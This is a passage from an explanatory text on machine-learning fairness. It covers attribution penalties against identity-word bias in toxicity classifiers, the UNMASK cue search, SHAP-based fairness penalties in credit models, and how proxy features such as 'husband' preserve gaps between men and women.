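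They traced the fault to the training data, 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About a tenth of all comments were toxic, so nearly 60% of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. The classifier had seen too few harmless uses of the word to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

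The harm depends on how a website uses the scores. If it automatically deletes high-scoring comments, people will find it hard to discuss anything that involves the word "gay". If it moves those comments to the front of a queue for human review, they may appear sooner than other comments.

### From diagnosis to penalty

In *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, Liu and Avci (2019) trained a neural network on 95,692 of these Wikipedia comments. The network gave "I am gay" a toxicity score of 0.915 and "I am straight" a score of 0.085. They used integrated gradients, a method related to SHAP, to divide the score for "I am gay" among its words, and "gay" received most of it. Across the test comments, the average attribution was 0.272 for "gay" and −0.002 for the vocabulary as a whole.

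Liu and Avci decided that identity words should not affect the score and wrote a list of them. They then retrained the network with an attribution penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\sum_i(a_i-t_i)^2 .$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, aᵢ is the attribution of word i, and tᵢ is its target. The target is 0 for words on the list and the current attribution for any other word, so only listed words can add to the penalty.

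Here is an example with invented numbers. A network outputs 0.10 for an empty comment and 0.70 for "My brother is gay". The attributions are 0.01 for "my", −0.03 for "brother", 0.02 for "is" and 0.60 for "gay", which add up to 0.60, the difference between the two outputs. Only "gay" is on the list, so with λ = 10 the penalty is 10 × 0.60² = 3.6. If training reduces the attribution of "gay" to 0.05 and nothing else changes, the output falls to 0.15 and the penalty to 0.025.

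The comment is harmless, so the ordinary loss also favours the lower score here. But most comments with "gay" in the training data are toxic. Suppose that 58% of them are, and that the network gives them all the same score because their other words reveal nothing:

| | Score 0.70 | Score 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, harmless comment | 1.20 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary loss, toxic comment | 0.36 | 1.90 |
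| Average ordinary loss | 0.71 | 1.17 |
| Penalty | 3.60 | 0.03 |
| Average total loss | 4.31 | 1.19 |

Without the penalty, the network learns to give comments with identity words a higher toxicity score because doing so lowers its average loss. With the penalty, the higher score increases the loss instead, but the network then misses toxic comments containing identity words unless it can recognise them by their other words.

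Liu and Avci set λ to 10⁶, the value with the best F1 score on a separate set of comments. F1 combines the share of flagged comments that are toxic with the share of toxic comments that the classifier flags. At that strength, an attribution of just 0.01 adds a penalty of 100, which nearly rules out nonzero attributions. Training took 30 minutes instead of one, or six minutes with a coarser estimate of the attributions.

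The same formula can also make the network rely more on a word. Setting a target of 1 for known toxic words made the network more accurate when it had only 1% or 5% of the training data. The benefit faded with more data, because the network then learned those words through ordinary training.

### Error rates before and after

After retraining, "I am gay" scored 0.141 and "I am straight" 0.144. Liu and Avci compared their penalty with two simpler remedies. One gave comments with identity words ten times the weight in training. The other replaced every identity word with the same placeholder. Liu and Avci also tried adding the penalty to an already trained network for two more passes through the data.

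They tested the networks on real comments and on sentences made from templates, such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", with a different identity word in the blank each time. Dixon and colleagues had developed the templates, along with a measure of unequal treatment:

$$\text{false-positive gap}=\sum_{t}\bigl|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\bigr|.$$

FPR is the share of harmless sentences that the classifier wrongly flags, and FPRₜ is that share among harmless sentences containing word t. The false-negative gap is calculated the same way, using the share of toxic sentences that the classifier misses. In this table, the false alarms and missed toxic comments are percentages of all real comments that contain an identity word.

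| Training | Accuracy, all real comments | False alarms | Missed toxic comments | AUROC, templates | False-positive gap | False-negative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.5% | 1.1% | 5.7% | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| Extra weight | 95.7% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 0.850 | 2.90 | 3.06 |
| Masking | 93.9% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty | 95.8% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
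| Penalty added afterwards | 95.5% | 0.7% | 6.4% | 0.925 | 0.00 | 0.19 |

The penalty nearly eliminated both gaps without reducing accuracy, while masking made the classifier miss many more toxic comments. On real comments, however, the penalty reduced false alarms only from 1.1% to 0.8%, and five training runs may be too few to establish a difference that small. The large improvement was on the templates, which are artificial and test the kind of word the penalty targets.

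Masking identity words automatically removes the gap in scores between sentences that differ only in those words, because the classifier sees the same sentence each time, but the shared score can still be wrong. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) reports a classifier that gave "Some people are gay" a toxicity score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. After masking, both scored 0.61, so a website with a cut-off of 0.5 would have flagged both.

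Dixon and colleagues had repaired the fault without attributions, by adding 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to balance the data. AUROC on the templates rose from 0.952 to 0.960 and hardly changed on ordinary comments. Adding the same number of random passages instead lowered the template AUROC to 0.946, so the improvement depended on which passages were added.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues ran a more realistic test of an attribution penalty in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). They trained BERT, a widely used language model, to detect hate speech in posts from the social network Gab. They again penalised the squared attribution, but measured a word's attribution by deleting the word and averaging the change in score over many versions of the surrounding text. They counted false alarms on 12,500 *New York Times* articles that contained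 the listed words, assuming that none was hate speech.

| Training | F1, Gab posts | *Times* articles correctly left unflagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.9% | 77.8% |
| Listed words deleted | 63.4% | 89.8% |
| Weak penalty | 69.5% | 83.2% |
| Strong penalty | 66.7% | 90.1% |

The strong penalty prevented as many false alarms as deletion did and hurt performance on Gab posts less. Results varied by several points between runs, so the differences in F1 are less certain than the drop in false alarms. The news articles are still better evidence than the template sentences, because journalists wrote them for readers rather than to test a classifier.

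### What the list leaves out

All these methods require a developer to know in advance which words the classifier should ignore. Dixon and colleagues wrote a list of 51 identity terms by hand. Kennedy and colleagues picked 25 from the words with the largest weights in a linear classifier. Such a ranking can suggest candidates, but a person still has to separate the identity words from the insults, which also rank highly because they do indicate toxicity.

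Masking may give no protection to identity words missing from the list. Garg and colleagues masked 35 identity words and held out 12 others. They measured the average change in a harmless comment's score when they swapped one identity word for another. Masking reduced this average from 0.140 to zero for the masked words, but only from 0.091 to 0.090 for the held-out words.

An incomplete list can even do damage. *Entropy-based Attention Regularization Frees Unintended Bias Mitigation from Lists* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022) applied Kennedy and colleagues' penalty to a classifier of misogynistic tweets, then removed "women" and "woman" from the penalty's list of 24 words. The second column of the table shows how well each classifier separated hateful from harmless template sentences about the same group.

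| Training | AUROC within each group, templates | F1, real tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.0% | 69.6% |
| Penalty, full list | 78.1% | 57.4% |
| Penalty, two words missing | 68.6% | 51.1% |
| Attention method, no list | 80.1% | 70.9% |

With the two words missing from the list, the classifier did worse than one with no penalty. Even with the full list, the penalty lowered F1 on real tweets by 12 points, so Liu and Avci's result of no accuracy loss does not hold everywhere.

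The last row shows Attanasio and colleagues' own method. BERT builds its representation of each word from the other words in the sentence, and their training loss penalises representations that draw on only a few of them. This discourages the model from relying on any single word, whether or not that word is on a list. The method did well in English, but in Italian every method they tested on the templates, including their own, performed close to chance.

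Using a list of identity words is also a problem when the identity word is what makes a comment toxic. "That's so gay" can be an insult in a way that "That's so straight" is not. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier ignores identity words even when someone uses them as insults.

Garg and colleagues measured the problem in a classifier retrained with a different penalty, which penalises differences between its scores for a comment and for a copy with another identity word. The retrained classifier missed 83 toxic comments that the original had caught. One author judged that the particular identity word mattered in 27 of them. Applying the penalty only to harmless comments did not help, because the network learned nearly identical representations for all the identity words and then used them in toxic comments too.

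Penalising the word's average effect over many contexts, as Kennedy and colleagues did, may be a better compromise. It makes the classifier less likely to treat "gay" as toxic in general, but the classifier can still respond to particular combinations of words.

Garg and colleagues' penalty needs a list of words but no attributions, and it directly targets the behaviour developers want to change. Liu and Avci did not compare their method with it, so their results show that an attribution penalty can fix this fault, but not that developers need attributions to fix it.

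### UNMASK: searching for the cues

A developer who doesn't know which words to list is in the same position as an inspector looking for an unknown shortcut in X-rays. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a system from August 2026 that looks for such cues in text automatically. It does not use attributions. On CivilComments, a large public collection of online comments, it worked as follows:

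1. GPT-4o, a large language model, read batches of training comments without their labels and proposed 1,695 surface patterns. It wrote each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, such as a check for religious words.
2. The system corrected faulty code with the help of a second language model, Qwen3-32B, and removed duplicates, which left 223 patterns.
3. A statistical test kept patterns that were associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another. The system chose ten of them, favouring strong and common associations.
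4. A screening test checked whether the classifier made more mistakes in the direction of each cue.
5. An edit test removed the cue from comments and measured how the classifier's output changed.

The screening test uses examples where the cue and the correct label disagree. If religious words are associated with toxicity, the software counts how often the classifier labels harmless comments containing those words as toxic, and compares this with the rate for comments without religious words. Toxic comments with religious words would be less informative, because a classifier could label them correctly with or without using the cue.

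A higher rate does not prove that the cue is responsible, since comments about religion might be more heated in other ways. In the edit test, GPT-4o therefore rewrites comments to remove the cue without changing their correct label. Code checks that the cue is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks that the label still applies. A cue passes if removing it lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average and the drop is statistically significant.

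Screening rejected none of the ten cues on CivilComments and none of the ten in the other main task, judging whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. The edit test was stricter. In the sentence task, nine cues passed for BERT and six for RoBERTa, a related model with more training. The cue with the strongest statistical association failed for both, although it had only 27 edited examples. On film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava could test 13 cues, and none passed, even though all were strongly associated with a label. So a classifier does not necessarily use a cue that is common in the data.

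On CivilComments, all ten cues passed for both models. Six of the cues contained identity words, and together they covered six of the eight groups that the dataset's creators had marked. The system missed "male" and "female", so a developer who relied on it for a word list would have left out the kind of word that caused the harm in Attanasio and colleagues' experiment.

Insults such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect of any cue. Removing them lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 67 percentage points. Calling them a spurious cue seems wrong, because an insult is often what makes a comment toxic. The edit test, like an attribution, cannot show whether a classifier should depend on a word.

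The sizes of these effects are also uncertain. An edit often removed several cues at once, so the 43-point drop for religious words is an upper limit on their own effect. Removing the target of an attack also tends to make the attack milder. A human reviewer judged that the original label was still correct for 49 of 50 edited CivilComments examples, but a comment can become milder and still be toxic.

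UNMASK both finds faults in models and repairs them. It sorts the training comments by cue and label, takes an equal number from each combination so that the cue no longer predicts the label, and retrains only the classifier's last layer on this balanced data. Ravuru and Srivastava measured accuracy separately for toxic and harmless comments about each of the eight identity groups and reported the lowest of the 16 figures.

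| Model | Lowest group accuracy before | Lowest group accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.0% | 71.8% |
| RoBERTa | 55.7% | 72.1% |

This is about as good as the 70.1% cited for the same kind of repair with human-labelled groups. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Before the repair, accuracy was lowest on toxic comments that mentioned Christians. BERT's improvement therefore mainly shows that it missed fewer toxic comments, which is the opposite error to flagging "I am gay" as toxic. The improvement does not show whether BERT became more or less accurate on harmless comments about these groups.

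The choice of cues also affects which errors remain. Ravuru and Srivastava tried a different repair method, which gives less weight to training examples whose labels can be predicted from the cues alone. They tested it with UNMASK's cues and with cues from three simpler searches. For all eight groups, UNMASK's cues gave higher accuracy on harmless comments but lower accuracy on toxic ones than the average of the simpler searches. A website choosing between these sets of cues has to decide how many toxic comments it will miss to avoid flagging people who merely mention who they are.

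## Credit and income models trained with a SHAP penalty

Developers could penalise the toxic-comment classifiers' attributions to identity words because those words were inputs. If a lender leaves age and sex out of its model, there are no attributions to them to penalise, but the model's scores can still differ between groups because other inputs act as proxies. In *Fairness by Explicability and Adversarial SHAP Learning* (2020), Hickey, Di Stefano and Vasileiou, who worked at the credit-reporting company Experian, proposed training the lender's model using SHAP values computed for a second model, which predicts the lender's scores from group membership.

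### Fairness as an outside auditor sees it

People who suspect a lender of discrimination rarely see its model, so they look at the scores people received and try to explain the pattern, for instance by saying that older people score lower. Hickey and colleagues call such an explanation a surrogate model, and argue that outsiders build one even if only in their heads. They cite the viral tweet that accused Apple's new credit card of sexism in 2019 and led New York regulators to investigate.

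Under the Experian definition, an auditor tests a lender's model by training a surrogate model to predict the lender's scores from the protected attribute Z, and possibly from other features or the true outcomes. The lender's model is fair by that auditor's test if the average SHAP value of Z in the surrogate is the same for both groups. A stronger version requires the SHAP value of Z to be zero for everyone.

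Two auditors can therefore disagree about the same model. Suppose the score is 0.2 + 0.6I, where I is 1 for a high income and 0 otherwise, and 80% of group A but only 20% of group B have high incomes. The average score is 0.68 for group A and 0.32 for group B. One auditor uses a surrogate that contains only the group and finds a gap of 0.36. The other adds income to the surrogate and finds that income explains every score, so the attribution to the group is zero.

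A lender worried about angry customers or journalists has reason to care about the simpler surrogate, because outsiders often can't build a better one. People who think groups should receive equal average scores, whatever causes the difference between them, would also accept the simpler surrogate, but someone who considers income a legitimate reason for a higher score would not.

American law is in dispute on a similar question. *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (Husch Blackwell, 2026), a law firm update, describes a rule that took effect in July 2026, in which the federal consumer finance regulator takes the position that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact, meaning unequal results from a policy that doesn't mention the group. Two civil rights and community organisations sued in October to restore the ban on disparate impact. *Trump Administration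 Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes that ban as covering practices that have discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification. So even under the older rule, a gap between groups was not enough to show that a lender had broken the law, and a surrogate that contains only the group cannot show whether the lender had a good reason for the gap.

### SHAPSqueeze

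The first of the two Experian methods adds a penalty to the training loss:

$$\mathcal L=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}+\lambda\,C\sum_i\phi_i^2,\qquad \phi_i=\beta\,(z_i-\mathbb E[Z]).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. φᵢ is the SHAP value of Z for person i in the surrogate, zᵢ is 1 for the privileged group and 0 for the other, and C is a constant that brings the two terms to a similar size. The researchers used XGBoost, a program that builds an ensemble of decision trees one after another. Each round goes as follows:

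1. The trees built so far give every training example a score.
2. The software fits a straight line, α + βz, to those scores. This line is the surrogate.
3. It computes each person's SHAP value, β(z − E[Z]).
4. It squares these values, adds them up and multiplies the sum by C.
5. It works out how the total loss would change if each person's score rose slightly, and builds the next tree to move the scores in the direction that lowers the loss.

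Suppose there are five applicants. Three belong to the privileged group and score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and the other two score 0.5 and 0.3. The group averages are 0.8 and 0.4, so β is 0.4, and E[Z] is 0.6. The SHAP value of Z is 0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16 in the privileged group and 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24 in the other. These values differ by 0.40, which equals β. With C = 1, the penalty is 3 × 0.16² + 2 × 0.24² = 0.192. If later trees bring the averages to 0.70 and 0.55, β falls to 0.15 and the penalty to 0.027.

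The slope of the penalty with respect to a person's score is 2C times that person's SHAP value. In the example, the slope is 0.32 for each privileged applicant and −0.48 for each of the others, so the penalty pushes the first group's scores down and the second group's up. The push is the same for everyone in a group, however creditworthy they are. Z is not an input to the trees, so they can shift the scores this way only through features that differ between the groups.

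Using a surrogate also avoids a problem in Saadallah's method, which is that a tree model's own SHAP values are not differentiable. The slope of the surrogate's straight line depends smoothly on the scores, and XGBoost can use any loss that depends smoothly on them.

### SHAPEnforce

The other method changes AdaBoost, an older algorithm that trains a series of simple classifiers and combines their weighted votes. After each round, AdaBoost gives more weight to the examples that the latest classifier got wrong and less to the ones it got right, so the next classifier concentrates on the mistakes. SHAPEnforce mixes this with a factor based on SHAP values:

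$$w_i\leftarrow w_i\Bigl[(1-\lambda)\,e^{\pm a}+\lambda\,e^{P_i}\Bigr].$$

Here a is larger for a more accurate classifier, and its sign is positive for a mistake and negative for a correct answer. Pᵢ is −φᵢ for people whose true outcome is favourable and 0 for everyone else. The researchers fit the surrogate only to people with favourable outcomes because they wanted to reduce the equal opportunity difference, the gap in approvals among people who would repay.

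Suppose β is again 0.4 and E[Z] is 0.6 among those people, the latest classifier was wrong on a quarter of the weighted examples, and λ is 0.5. The weights change by these factors before the software rescales them to sum to one:

| Applicant | AdaBoost, wrong | AdaBoost, right | SHAPEnforce, wrong | SHAPEnforce, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay, privileged group | 3.00 | 0.33 | 1.93 | 0.59 |
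| Would repay, other group | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.14 | 0.80 |
| Would default | 3.00 | 0.33 | 2.00 | 0.67 |

People in the unprivileged group who would repay gain weight relative to the rest, as intended, but mistakes also lose weight relative to correct answers. A mistake here counts about three times as much as a correct answer, compared with nine times in ordinary AdaBoost. At λ = 0.9, the ratio for people in the unprivileged group who would repay is only about 1.2, so the algorithm has mostly stopped learning from its errors.

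SHAPEnforce uses only the SHAP values, so its surrogate could be any kind of model, but SHAPSqueeze requires a surrogate whose SHAP values change smoothly with the scores.

### Synthetic data and the Adult census

Hickey and colleagues tested both methods on three datasets. One was synthetic, with 100,000 people and 16 features per person. Ten features are unrelated to the group. The other six are higher on average in the privileged group. Four of them affect the outcome, and two are only proxies for group membership. Being in the privileged group also directly multiplies the odds of a favourable outcome by about 3.5. A model that closes the gap between the groups must lose some accuracy on this data, because the advantage is built into the true outcomes.

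The Adult dataset is the standard test case for research on fairness in tabular data. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced it to a 1994 survey by the US Census Bureau and counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used it. The dataset describes 48,842 people, and the task is to use features such as education and occupation to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. The Experian researchers treated sex as the protected attribute and removed race, marital status, relationship and native country.

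This table gives the effect of raising λ from 0 to 0.9. "Lower" marks a fall that the paper describes without a figure.

| Method and data | β | Demographic parity difference | Equal opportunity difference | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAPSqueeze, synthetic | 0.404 to 0.142 | down by about 0.35 | to 0.018 | down 0.04 | down 0.04 |
| SHAPSqueeze, Adult | lower | lower | lower | down 0.04, to 0.80 | down 0.04, to 0.83 |
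| SHAPEnforce, synthetic | down 63% | lower | lower | down 0.08, to 0.75 | down 0.03, to 0.84 |
| SHAPEnforce, Adult | down 84% | to 0.03 | to 0.01 | down 0.02 | down 0.01 |

AUC is another name for AUROC. The fall in β is weak evidence, because the researchers measured β on the test data with the same kind of surrogate they had used in training. The two gaps are proper tests of the model's behaviour, and both fell in every case.

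The SHAPSqueeze result on Adult is less impressive than it looks in the table. The penalised model is right 80% of the time, but a model that always predicts a low income would be right about 75% of the time, because about three quarters of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less. Precision, the share of predicted high earners who really are high earners, rose from 0.76 to 0.98. With an accuracy of 0.80, that precision is possible only if the model labels about one person in twenty as a high earner, when the true share is about one in four. This doesn't fit well with Hickey and colleagues' explanation that precision rose because the penalty raised scores past the threshold.

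The model makes so few favourable predictions that even if all of them went to men, the demographic parity difference between men and women would be only about 0.08. *FFB*, a benchmark by Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), reports a difference of 0.17 for an ordinary network on this dataset. Some of the improvement may therefore come from predicting high incomes for so few people.

The $50,000 cut-off is another problem. Ding and colleagues found that it lay at the 76th percentile of American incomes in 1994, but at the 89th for women. They rebuilt the dataset with exact incomes and tried other cut-offs. Three existing methods of enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more with a cut-off near $25,000, close to the median, than with one near $50,000. The small losses in the table might therefore not hold for a task where the favourable outcome is more common.

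### When every applicant passes

The third dataset, a commercial one, covered about 72,000 bank customers, and the model predicted from their current-account transactions whether they would default. The protected attribute was age, with people over 50 as the unprivileged group. The researchers set a cautious threshold for SHAPSqueeze, counting customers as good risks only if they scored at least 0.85.

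At λ = 0.9, every customer's score was above 0.85, so the model classified them all as non-defaulters. This made both fairness gaps exactly zero and raised accuracy from 0.744 to 0.837, the share of customers who did not default. These results are therefore not evidence that the penalty made the model fairer or better at predicting default.

Precision fell by about 0.12. From these figures we can work out roughly what a lender would have done with 1,000 applicants:

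| | No penalty | λ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 610 | 840 |
| Approved, would default | 30 | 160 |
| Refused, would repay | 230 | 0 |
| Refused, would default | 130 | 0 |

Accuracy rises because the cautious threshold had refused many good customers, and accuracy treats refusing a good customer as just as bad as approving a defaulter. For a lender, approving a defaulter costs more. If a repaid loan earns £100 and a default loses £1,000, the cautious threshold makes £31,000 and the more accurate one loses £76,000.

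A rule that approves everyone or refuses everyone has no gap between groups, so its demographic parity difference and equal opportunity difference are both zero. SHAPEnforce refused everyone on the same data when λ was above 0.6, because all scores fell below its threshold of 0.5. A fairness gap therefore needs to be read alongside the approval rate and the default rate among approved customers.

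Hickey and colleagues explain why the gaps vanish and recommend other settings. For SHAPSqueeze they suggest λ = 0.7, where the demographic parity difference is 0.035, the equal opportunity difference 0.013 and β 0.014. They call the loss in performance tolerable, but precision had already fallen by about 0.10 to near 0.86, only slightly above the 0.84 that comes from approving everyone. For SHAPEnforce they suggest λ = 0.2, which cut the gaps by 50% and 61% and left AUC unchanged. Precision was 0.85 with this setting and only about 0.01 higher without the penalty, so the ordinary AdaBoost model was barely screening anyone out at that threshold.

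It is not clear why the SHAPSqueeze scores rose so much. Adding the same amount to everyone's score does not change β, so the penalty creates no direct incentive for a uniform increase.

Since AUC fell by only 0.07, the scores still ranked customers to some extent, and a lender could raise the threshold, which might bring the gaps back. At λ = 0.9, β was only 0.006, but the scores were also compressed into the range above 0.85, so even a small difference between groups could affect who is approved. In the extreme case, if all younger customers scored 0.906 and all older ones 0.900, β would be 0.006, and a threshold of 0.903 would approve every younger customer and no older one.

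A penalty on β can thus reward a model for bunching its scores together. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) instead limits R², the share of the variation in the predictions that group membership explains. In the extreme case above, R² is 1, its maximum, because group membership explains all of the remaining variation.

### What a surrogate with one input misses

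A straight line fitted to the scores of two groups passes through each group's average, so its slope, β, depends only on the difference between the averages. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which four people in one group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the other group score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, so β is zero. But a lender that approves scores of 0.5 or higher would approve one in five of the first group and everyone in the second.

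This also happened when Han and colleagues trained a network on US employment data with a penalty on the difference in average scores. The averages for men and women became almost equal, but the distributions still differed visibly. They recommend measuring the area between the two groups' cumulative score curves, which equals the gap in approval rates averaged over all thresholds. In the small example, this area is 0.16. They also prove that the difference in averages cannot exceed this area, so a large β guarantees a gap at some thresholds, but a small β does not rule one out.

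Giving the surrogate only two groups also loses information. A model could favour people in their fifties and penalise people over 70, and the average for everyone over 50 might then match the average for the young. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) finds more generally that how developers encode a feature such as age can change its SHAP values.

Even an auditor who sees the full model can be misled, because a protected attribute can have an independent SHAP value of zero while the model relies on a proxy for it. In *Beyond Demographic Parity*, Mougan, State and colleagues (2023) prove that this cannot happen in a linear model with independent features, but show that with dependent features the conditional value can be zero too. In their example, a model's output depends only on X, which is equally likely to be −2, −1, 1 or 2, and the protected attribute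 is X². The attribute's independent and conditional SHAP values are both zero, yet the highest and lowest outputs all go to people for whom X² is 4. Their remedy is to compare the attributions of all features between groups, as Ferrara also does.

### Penalising the difference directly

With a single yes-or-no input, the slope of the fitted line is the difference between the two average scores. The SHAPSqueeze penalty for N people, of whom a share p belong to the privileged group, is therefore

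$$C\sum_i\phi_i^2=C\,N\,p(1-p)\,\beta^2=C\,N\,p(1-p)\,(\bar s_1-\bar s_0)^2,$$

where s̄₁ and s̄₀ are the average scores. For the five applicants this gives 5 × 0.24 × 0.16 = 0.192, as before. A developer who had never heard of SHAP could penalise the squared difference in average scores, multiply it by a suitable constant and train exactly the same model. In the version that the Experian researchers tested, then, SHAP supplies an interpretation of the penalty and no extra effect on the model.

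SHAP might contribute more with a richer surrogate, which the method allows. If the straight-line surrogate also included income, β would be the difference in scores between people with equal incomes, and the penalty would not apply to any gap that income explains. But the SHAP value would still be the coefficient times the distance from the average, so the developer could penalise the coefficient instead. The Shapley calculation would add something only if the surrogate were curved or included interactions, which Hickey and colleagues left for later. They also didn't compare their methods with any other fairness penalty.

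Such penalties exist for boosted trees too. *FairXGBoost* (Ravichandran, Khurana and colleagues at American Express, 2020) adds a term to XGBoost's loss that discourages predictions from matching group membership. On the Adult dataset, accuracy fell by 4.4 percentage points when the method raised the unprivileged group's rate of favourable predictions to 80% of the other group's, compared with 1.9 to 3.0 points for three rival methods. *FairGBM* (2022) instead constrains the groups' error rates while LightGBM builds its trees.

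The *FFB* benchmark gives the best idea of what a different penalty could achieve. Han and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, and one of the methods they tested was a direct penalty on the gap between groups. HSIC, a penalty that needs no attributions, gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness overall, although it did less well on images. It measures any form of statistical dependence between the predictions and the group, so it can respond to differences in the spread of the scores that β misses.

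SHAP may be more useful to a lender for explaining a gap in average score between two groups than for penalising it. Because of local accuracy, the gap equals the sum, over the model's own inputs, of the differences in average attribution between the groups. SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* uses this to divide a gap among the inputs. If 0.10 of a 0.15 gap came from income and 0.05 from the type of shop where customers spend, a lender might defend the first part and look for a way to remove the second. The one-input surrogate assigns the whole 0.15 to age.

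## An income model that replaced sex with proxies

The Experian researchers penalised a gap in scores. If a model takes sex as an input, developers might instead penalise that feature's influence, much as Liu and Avci did with identity words. Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020) tested this approach on the Adult dataset in *Explainability for Fair Machine Learning*.

The researchers trained a small neural network to predict high incomes from 12 features, including sex. They then trained it a little longer with a penalty on how much each prediction changed when they switched the person's sex and kept the other features fixed. After this, switching sex no longer affected the output, the Shapley value of sex fell to zero, and accuracy on the test data stayed the same.

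But the network still made the same prediction as before for more than 98% of the people in the test data. The demographic parity difference between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The attributions to marital status and relationship had risen, which means the network was now using these features in place of sex. One category of the relationship feature is "husband", which nearly always identifies a man. The Experian researchers had removed both features before training.

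### Not reading sex and not depending on it

A model f does not read sex if, for every combination x of the other features,

$$f(x,\text{man})=f(x,\text{woman}).$$

Demographic parity requires the model's outputs to have the same distribution among men as among women. It compares real men with real women, who also differ in their other features, whereas the first condition compares a person with an imaginary copy who differs only in sex.

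Suppose there are as many men as women, and three quarters of the men are husbands. A model predicts the chance of a high income as 0.1 + 0.1M + 0.4H, where M is 1 for a man and H is 1 for a husband. Developers then retrain it to reproduce these scores as closely as possible without using M. One in five non-husbands is a man, so their average score was 0.12, and the new model predicts 0.12 + 0.48H.

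| | Original model | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a husband | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score of any other man | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Score of a woman | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Average score of men | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Average score of women | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Gap in average score | 0.40 | 0.36 |

The retrained model does not use sex, but nine tenths of the gap remains. At a cut-off of 0.5, both models predict a high income for every husband and for nobody else, so no prediction changes.

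Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, show where the proxy's extra weight comes from. In their example, past interest rates on loans depended on salary x₁ and race z but not on postcode x₂:

$$y=\beta_0-x_1-z .$$

If developers fit a linear model to these rates without using race, they get

$$\hat y=\beta_0-x_1-r\,x_2,$$

where r is the correlation between postcode and race. The postcode had no effect on the original rates and gains one only because it helps to reconstruct race. Removing the postcode too may not be enough, because several harmless-looking features can act as a proxy together. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives the example of a browsing history that reveals gender.

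Grabowicz and colleagues want to remove the influence of the protected attribute without increasing the influence of anything else. In the income example, they would average the original score over both sexes, which gives 0.15 + 0.4H and a gap of 0.30. The effect of being a husband stays at 0.4 instead of rising to 0.48. The remaining gap violates demographic parity, but they accept it because the law can allow a feature that differs between groups if a business has a good reason to use it.

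### Fairness Shapley values

Begley and colleagues proposed dividing the gap itself among the features. Their method gives each man's score a positive weight and each woman's score a negative one:

$$g(x)=w\,f(x),\qquad w=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/p(\text{man}) & \text{for a man}\\ -1/p(\text{woman}) & \text{for a woman.}\end{cases}$$

The payoff v(S) is the expected value of g when the features in S are known and the others come from background data. The weight always follows the person's real sex, even when the software fills in a different value for the sex feature. Local accuracy then gives, for each person,

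$$\sum_i\phi_i=w\,\bigl(f(x)-\mathbb E[f]\bigr).$$

The next step is to average over everyone. Dividing by each group's share of the population turns the two halves of this average into group averages, and the term E[f] cancels because it enters once with each sign:

$$\sum_i\Phi_i=\mathbb E[f\mid\text{man}]-\mathbb E[f\mid\text{woman}].$$

Here Φᵢ is the fairness Shapley value of feature i. The weight w doesn't depend on which features are known, so it multiplies a person's ordinary SHAP values. Φᵢ is therefore the average SHAP value of feature i among men minus its average among women. SHAP's documentation divides a gap among features in the same way.

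In the income example, the original model has fairness Shapley values of 0.10 for sex and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30 for being a husband. The retrained model has values of 0 and 0.48 × 0.75 = 0.36. The penalty moved credit from sex to its proxy, but the values still have to add up to the gap. This sum depends only on the scores and on who belongs to which group, so making the model rely on a different feature lowers it only if the scores become more equal.

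The individual values have no such protection, because retraining can swap the order of two closely correlated features. According to *The Attribution Impossibility*, if one of them is a proxy for a protected attribute and the other is harmless, an audit of a single model is right half the time. With three protected attributes, each with such a proxy, the audit gets all three right only one time in eight. The paper recommends averaging the attributions of many retrained models.

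Another way to find the responsible features is to retrain without them. In *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 small models on Adult, each on a random fifth of the people and a random fifth of the features. For each feature, they compared the average gap between men and women in the models that lacked it with the average gap across all models. Being a husband widened the gap the most. Because each model lacked most of the features, those that could substitute for a proxy were often missing along with it, which should make the proxy's effect easier to see. They did not compare their scores with fairness Shapley values, which they thought would take too much computation for so many features.

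### What the guarantee depends on

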